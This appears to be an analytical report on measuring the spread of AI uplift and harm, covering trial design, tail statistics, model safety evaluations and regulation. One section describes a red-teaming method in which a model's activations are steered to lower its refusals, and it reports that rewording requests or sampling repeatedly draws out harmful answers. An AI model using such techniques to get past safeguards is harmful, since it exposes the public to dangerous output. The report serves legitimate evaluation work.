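Suppose AI gives one person in 1,000 an enormous advantage. The chance that a group of 77 people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.999⁷⁷, or about 7%. To raise that chance to 95%, a trial would need to give AI to about 3,000 people, and an equally large control group would bring the total to about 6,000. Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who discussed 16 studies. The median number of participants in those studies was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

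Even if a trial includes such a person, researchers still have to recognise that the AI made the difference. One brilliant result in the AI group might come from someone who would have done just as well without AI. If one person in 1,000 can do the task without AI and two in 1,000 can do it with AI, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

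Evaluators are more likely to include someone who gains enormously if they correctly guess which groups have more such people and recruit from them. If one in 50 members of competitive hacking teams gains enormously, for example, a sample of about 150 members has a 95% chance of including at least one. Finding one would show that such people exist, which may be all a developer needs to know before deciding on safeguards. It wouldn't show how common they are among all users unless the evaluators also knew how common they were outside the teams.

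### Volunteers and attackers

Even a perfect measurement of how uplift varies among volunteers might not apply to attackers. Paskov and colleagues point out that the students and professionals who stand in for attackers have different motives, incentives and constraints.

Hong and colleagues recruited participants from the Boston area through advertisements at universities, on social media and at community events, and paid them an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the study. Participants worked four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. A determined attacker might work every evening for two years, email a professor with a plausible cover story, and find a partner who knows the techniques. But an attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided, and do it all without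 attracting police attention.

It's unclear whether these differences make average uplift among volunteers too high or too low. Persistence should raise success rates both with and without AI. Someone willing to spend two years on a problem may eventually find in a textbook what an AI would have explained in a minute, so the AI might save time without changing the result. But people may also need persistence to get past an AI's early mistakes. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of dying cells might have got them a useful diagnosis. A more motivated person would probably have tried it.

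Paying volunteers a large bonus for success could make them more like attackers in at least one respect. But Paskov and colleagues note that stronger incentives also give the control group a reason to use AI secretly. Even without such a bonus, four of the 76 controls in Hong and colleagues' trial reported occasionally using AI tools.

No bonus can make volunteers want to hurt people, so a trial still can't measure the covariance between uplift and the inclination to attack.

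### Skill that keeps changing

Several of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that participants' skill with AI greatly affects uplift, because results depend on how people phrase requests, judge the answers and combine AI with other tools. One, who works at an AI company, expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

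If that's right, dispersion measured today may soon be out of date. Another practitioner said that repeating a study with the same people six months later wouldn't be a clean comparison, because they would have become more familiar with language models. A third thought that studies confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use a newly released model after several years of practice. The second usually matters more for a decision about release, especially if the developer can't withdraw the model later.

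The practitioners suggested measuring participants' AI skill before the trial, dividing people with similar skill evenly between the groups, adjusting for skill in the analysis, and giving everyone some training. The first three would help researchers find out whether uplift depends on skill, but training could make that harder. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour course so that they would start with a similar familiarity with language models. This makes the average easier to interpret, but it also removes some of the variation that exists among real users. Researchers who want to measure dispersion might do better to leave beginners untrained, or to train a random half of the AI group and see how much more those people gain.

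### Novices or people with some expertise

Evaluators also disagree about whom to recruit. One argument for novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would kill on a huge scale given the chance, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include only 0.2 on average. Novices are also easier to study. Hong and colleagues found 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, whereas experts vary widely, from recent graduates to professors with twenty years in virology.

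The main reason to study people with some expertise is that they may benefit from AI before novices do, in which case a developer who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get the warning too late. People with some expertise know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that an AI could supply. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to judge what an AI tells them, and that this may explain why trained researchers have had more success working with AI. Some past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher was behind the 2001 anthrax letters.

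Experts may also gain less from AI, since they can already do much of the work. Righetti's estimates for engineered viruses can be used to compare the size of each group with its uplift. Multiplying a group's size by its yearly rate of attempts gives the expected number of attempts per year. Multiplying that by the group's gain from AI gives the expected number of extra attempts per year in which the person can make the virus.

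| Group | Expected attempts per year | Gain from AI | Extra capable attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 0.045 | 20 points | 0.009 |
| People with a science, engineering or mathematics degree | 0.6 | 10 points | 0.06 |
| Others | 2 | 0.9 points | 0.018 |

About 70% of the added risk comes from the middle group, because there are far more of them than specialists and they gain far more than the general public. The attempt rates are mostly guesses. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change those rates and that every successful attack does equal harm, though an expert's virus might be much worse. But the middle group would still contribute the most even if specialists were six times as likely to attempt an attack as Righetti assumes.

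The "novices" in Hong and colleagues' trial were closer to this middle group than the word suggests. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, although few had much practical experience. A better trial for estimating total risk would recruit from all three groups, report uplift separately for each, and weight the results by the likely number of attackers in each group. A developer that can test only one group, and mainly wants an early warning, should choose people with some expertise. If they gain nothing, novices probably won't either, whereas experts may already benefit from a model that doesn't help novices.

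## Which second number should be reported, and for which decision?

An evaluator who has measured how harm varies still has to summarise the result. Variance is the most familiar summary, but there are at least five others, and the choice of summary can change which of two AI systems appears more dangerous.

### Six statistics on one dataset

Suppose that 100 people misuse each of two AI systems in a year, and that someone can measure the harm each person causes. In both deployments, C and D, 60 people cause no harm, 20 cause 1 unit each and ten cause 3 units each. Only the ten worst users differ. In C, nine of them cause 10 units each and one causes 360. In D, all ten cause 45 units each. Total harm is 500 units in both deployments, so the mean is 5 units per person.

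| | Deployment C | Deployment D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm per user | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 1,281 | 179 |
| Share of harm from the worst 20% of users | 96% | 96% |
| 95% quantile (the level that 95% of users don't exceed) | 10 | 45 |
| Expected shortfall (mean harm of the worst 5% of users) | 80 | 45 |
| Users who cause at least 100 units | 1% | 0% |

C looks worse by variance, expected shortfall and the share of users who reach 100 units, but D looks worse by the 95% quantile. The share of harm from the worst 20% is the same for both.

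Nearly all the variance in C comes from one person. Without that person, the variance would fall from 1,281 to about 8, so an evaluator who studied a random half of the users would have an even chance of missing that person and reporting that users hardly differed.

The share of harm from the worst 20% of users measures inequality but not scale, so it would still be 96% if every user caused a thousand times as much harm. The 95% quantile doesn't depend on how large the harms above it are. In C, it would still be 10 if the worst user caused 36,000 units of harm instead of 360.

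Expected shortfall includes the worst user, but it averages that person's harm with the harm from the next four, so a figure of 80 could also describe five people who caused 80 units each. Expected shortfall also depends heavily on the cut-off. Over the worst 10% of users it is 45 in both deployments, but over the worst 1% it is 360 in C and 45 in D.

The probability of crossing a danger threshold doesn't measure how far past it people go, and moving the threshold can reverse the ranking. C is worse when the threshold is 100 units, but D is worse when it is 40, because ten of D's users reach that level and only one of C's does.

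An exceedance curve gives the probability for every level of harm. The table shows six points on it.

| Harm of at least | Users in C | Users in D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40% | 40% |
| 3 units | 20% | 20% |
| 10 units | 10% | 10% |
| 45 units | 1% | 10% |
| 100 units | 1% | 0% |
| 360 units | 1% | 0% |

A reader with the full curve can calculate all the other statistics, including the mean, which is the area under the curve. But these two curves cross, so they don't show which deployment is worse overall. The end of the curve that matters most for disasters is also based on the least data, which in C is one person.

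The choice of statistic matters just as much with real losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) estimates that the median loss from a cyber incident is about $108,000 and the mean is $16.8 million. The mean is higher than the 90% quantile of $6.4 million, so more than nine in ten incidents cost less than the mean.

### When the variance is infinite

For some kinds of harm, the variance isn't usable. Many severe harms seem to follow a power law, in which the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α, where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, and if α is 2, they are a hundred times as rare.

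The variance depends on the average of the squared losses, and a loss ten times as large has a square a hundred times as large. If α is below 2, large losses don't become rare fast enough to compensate, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds more to the average than the range below it. If α is exactly 2, each range adds the same amount. In both cases the sum grows without limit, so the variance is infinite. By the same reasoning, the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less.

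Any real sample still has a finite variance, but that variance doesn't converge as the data accumulate. If α is 1.24, the sample variance typically grows about fourfold each time the number of records grows tenfold, because a larger sample usually contains a much larger maximum loss. Two teams studying the same kind of attack, one with 1,000 records and the other with 10,000, could therefore report very different variances without either making a mistake.

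Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, advise analysts who can't rule out an infinite mean to consider statistics based on the ranking of the data. Quantiles and the share of cases above a threshold both qualify.

The problem may affect superspreading too. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, collected 60 events, 45 from COVID-19 and 15 from SARS, in which one person infected more than six others. The largest was a 187-case outbreak in a Hong Kong apartment complex. They estimated a tail exponent between 1 and 2, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. The negative binomial model that epidemiologists normally use has a finite variance for every value of k and makes extreme events much rarer, so if Wong and Collins are right, no value of k describes the worst superspreaders correctly.

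Wong and Collins's evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Their 60 events came from published reports, and researchers are more likely to write about a large event than a small one. They tested whether noise and missing records could explain the result and concluded that they couldn't. But when they repeated the analysis with events from news reports and with contact-tracing data from South Korea, the estimated exponents ranged from about 1.25 to 3.3. The variance is finite when the exponent is above 2, so some of these estimates imply a finite variance.

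Terrorist attacks have a similar tail. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, Clauset and Wiegel (2009) give an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks between 1968 and 2008 that killed at least ten people. This is the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than α, so α is about 1.4. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) warned that models with thin tails would lead governments to greatly underestimate future casualties.

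More recent data on political violence are less clear. In *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) estimated power-law exponents for deaths per event between 2023 and 2025. Converted to the same scale, most of the exponents lie between 1.5 and 2.5, so the variance could be finite or infinite. Most of the events occurred in armed conflicts, which may differ from terrorism elsewhere. The researchers also assumed a power law without testing alternatives.

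For cyberattacks, researchers disagree about whether even the mean is finite. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) estimated α at 1.24 from 60,985 losses that victims reported to the French gendarmerie. The 95% range was 1.21 to 1.26, which gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. That range is probably too narrow, because it reflects only one method. A standard alternative applied to the same losses gave a range equivalent to about 0.7 to 1.8, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below.

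*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used three databases of incidents at companies and other organisations and found infinite mean and variance "in most cases". The French results may differ because many of the complaints came from individuals and small businesses, which have less to lose than the large companies whose breaches make the news.

The newest estimate of α, 0.74, comes from insurance claims. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied more than 150 incidents between 2020 and 2024 that each hit at least two organisations. They counted victims instead of money, though, and couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, which also produces extreme losses but has a finite mean and variance.

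| Type of harm | Tail exponent α | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People infected in coronavirus superspreading (Wong and Collins) | 1 to 2 | Finite | Infinite |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks (Clauset and Wiegel) | about 1.4 | Finite | Infinite |
| Deaths in conflict events, Yemen and Syria (Abdou and Johnson) | mostly 1.5 to 2.5 | Finite | Unclear |
| Cyber losses reported to French police (Dacorogna and colleagues) | 1.24 | Finite | Infinite |
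| Victims of cyber incidents with several victims (Henderson and colleagues) | 0.74 | Infinite | Infinite |

Real harms have an upper limit, because the money and lives that can be lost are finite. But if α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on where one sets that limit. With an α of 0.74, raising the maximum loss from 1,000 to 10,000 times the smallest loss nearly doubles the mean. Expected shortfall has the same weakness, because it is also a mean. Quantiles and exceedance probabilities don't, as long as the quantile or threshold is below the limit.

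An evaluator can still use variance for the results of an uplift trial, because a test score can't go above 100% and so its variance is always finite. Variance becomes a problem when someone converts uplift into deaths or dollars.

### AI evaluations that look past the average

A few researchers have begun to apply these statistics to AI models. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) ranked 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 by expected shortfall. Each model answered the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, and three AI judges graded every answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. *SHARP* converts each grade h to −ln(1 − h) and adds the four results. A grade of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the score and a grade of 0.99 adds 4.6, so the worst answers count for much more. The table shows five of the models. Its last column follows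 from the other two, because the worst 5% of prompts contribute 0.05 times the expected shortfall to the mean.

| Model | Mean score | Expected shortfall, worst 5% of prompts | Share of total score from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
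| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Ranking the 11 models by expected shortfall instead of the mean swaps only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose means differ by 3% and expected shortfalls by 8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper presents them as an example of the tail changing the decision. Expected shortfall varies about fivefold across the models, and the mean nearly fourteenfold.

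The mean alone would therefore have been enough to rank these models. The two numbers together also show that a few prompts account for a larger share of the total in the safer models. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score comes from about 45 prompts, so its developer might be able to remove much of the remaining problem by finding out what those prompts have in common.

The scores also depend on how reliable the judges are, and two of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models being ranked. But leaving out any one judge changed the ranking only slightly. A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer.

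Each model in that study answered each prompt once, but a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times might comply on the next attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When the researchers took only each model's most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

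Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers used a shortcut called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marks each one as harmful or not. Then they correct for having used the wrong model:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x).

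Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten, with each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version. If researchers take 500 samples from the original, they have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers. If they take 500 from the unsafe version, they'll see about 50. Each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which is the original model's true rate.

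The method works badly if the unsafe version is too different from the original, because a few answers with huge weights then dominate the average. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' predictions or by switching back to the original partway through an answer, and they choose the settings that should give the most stable estimates. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

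The comparison with direct sampling isn't a strict test for the rarest answers. If the true probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, then 10,000 direct samples have a 37% chance of containing none. Some of the paper's estimates are far smaller, such as five in a trillion, and nobody could check those by direct sampling.

The wording of a request also greatly affects the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another AI model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

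Angell and colleagues then used estimates for some requests to predict the worst case among others. If a share F of requests have a probability of harm below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests reaches that level is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if F is 99.9% and n is 1,000, the chance is 63%. The predictions were accurate when the researchers tested them on the other 70% of their reworded requests. But they divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question probably ended up in both groups. That would have made the test easier than predicting the answers to new questions.

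The method needs access to a model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. The researchers tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying, but they explain how to extend it to models that do and to longer conversations.

Both studies measure what models write, not the harm users do. Both also weight every prompt in their test sets equally, whereas real users may ask one question a million times and another never.

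### Matching the statistic to the decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs to know how likely the model is to cross a danger threshold. The average can be a poor guide. Suppose a written protocol needs a score of 80 to be dangerous, and people using the model score 50 on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one person in 740 reaches 80 when the standard deviation is 10, and about one in 15 does when it is 20.

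This statistic has a large practical advantage because an ordinary trial can measure what share of each group reached 80, even though it can't measure how much AI helped each person. If 7% of the AI group and 1% of the control group reached 80, then access to AI raised the share of people who reach a dangerous level by 6 percentage points.

The developer also has to allow for uncertainty about that share. Suppose it has decided to add safeguards if more than 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the model's help, and 7 of 77 novices in a trial succeed. The success rate is 9.1%, just under the limit. But if the developer considered every rate equally likely before the trial, there is about a 48% chance that the true rate is above 10%. If 70 of 770 had succeeded, the success rate would be the same but the chance would be about 22%, and reporting only the success rate would hide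 that difference.

For safeguards that act on individual accounts, the second number should measure how concentrated the harm is among users. The most useful measure depends on how many accounts the developer's staff can investigate. In both C and D, banning the ten worst users would prevent 90% of the harm. If staff could investigate only one account, banning the worst user would prevent 72% of the harm in C but only 9% in D. The standard figure, the share of harm caused by the worst 20% of users, would not show this difference. As with superspreaders, a ban helps only if staff can recognise the account before its user does most of the damage.

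People who prepare for disasters need an exceedance curve for total harm per year rather than harm per user. A curve for individual users can't show how often the failure of a shared safeguard leads many of them to cause harm in the same year. A hospital might use the annual curve to prepare for the worst year in ten, and a government for the worst in 200.

Insurers already think in these terms. Henderson and colleagues used their power law to estimate how often to expect cyber incidents of various sizes relative to the 2023 breach of the file-transfer software MOVEit, the largest in their data. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the incidents to see how much the estimates varied.

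| Size compared with MOVEit | Average time between incidents | Standard deviation across resamples |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

An incident 100 times the size of MOVEit would cost up to an estimated $200 billion. If one happens every 206 years on average, the chance of at least one in the next decade is about 5%. A reinsurer could use that loss and its probability to decide how much capital to hold, which it couldn't do from a mean and a variance.

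### What the rules require

Existing rules refer to probability and severity, but none of the main ones requires developers to report how uplift or harm varies across users.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a measure of dispersion. Its AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, which would include its dispersion, but they may instead use a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single qualitative score. The Code also asks for a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, but doesn't prescribe how to calculate it.

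California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by a severity threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is one point on an exceedance curve, but the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and doesn't require a numerical probability. A thousand separate attacks that each caused $10 million in damage wouldn't reach the threshold, even though the total damage would be $10 billion. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law.

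Developers' frameworks mostly define their thresholds by what a model can help someone do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful help that enables novices to create known threats. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns help for groups such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Neither threshold specifies what share of novices or teams must succeed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 referred to additional expected harm, which is a mean.

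A developer could therefore report dispersion under any of these rules, or comply with all of them without mentioning it.

### Objections to publishing a second number

A second number may look more precise than it is, because tail statistics use only part of the data and are usually less certain than averages. In the study by Abhishek and colleagues, the confidence interval for Llama 3.1 405B's mean score extends about 7% either side of the estimate. The interval for its expected shortfall runs from 6.9 to 10.2, or roughly 20% either side. That study had 901 prompts, whereas in a trial with 77 people in the AI group, the worst 5% would be about four people.

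The insurance estimates show how a single figure can mislead. The standard deviation across resamples is three times the average interval of 206 years between incidents. That average is probably also too reassuring. Suppose half of the resamples imply one incident every 50 years and the other half imply one every 362 years. The average interval is 206 years, but the yearly probabilities are 2% and about 0.28%, which average 1.14%, or one incident every 88 years.

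A reader who sees only an average still has to guess the spread, and may well assume that everyone is close to the average. For a small trial, the best solution is to publish counts instead of a fitted tail. "Three of 77 people produced a workable protocol" is accurate whatever the distribution looks like, and readers can calculate a confidence interval themselves.

Developers might also choose whichever statistic makes their model look safest. The company behind deployment C could truthfully report that 95% of users cause no more than 10 units of harm, and the company behind D could report, also truthfully, that nobody causes more than 45. A developer can be just as selective with an average, for instance by reporting a difference when the ratio would look alarming.

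The usual remedy is to choose the statistic and its cut-off before seeing the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Evaluators can also repeat the analysis with other cut-offs to show whether the choice mattered. Abhishek and colleagues repeated their ranking with the worst 10% and the worst 2.5% of prompts, and it hardly changed. Publishing the whole exceedance curve would be better still, because critics could then test any cut-off.

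The most serious objection is that explaining why some people gain more than others could be unsafe. An evaluator might have to reveal that a model is most useful to people with a particular kind of training, at a particular step, when they ask for help in a particular way. That would tell a terrorist group whom to recruit and how to use the model. In a small trial, the explanation could also identify the most successful participant to anyone who knew who had taken part.

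An evaluator can publish how much results vary without publishing the reasons. The share of people who cross a danger threshold gives an attacker little practical help, but the public learns more from it than from an average. The evaluator can give regulators those people's traits and the prompts they used in confidence. Existing rules allow for this. California lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, provided they explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals. Under the EU's Code, the European Commission's AI Office receives the full report, while the public may see only a summary.

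If a developer keeps its analysis secret, outside researchers can't check it, and the developer could use public safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. An independent evaluator with access to the full data could at least confirm that the published share is correct and that the developer chose the threshold in advance.
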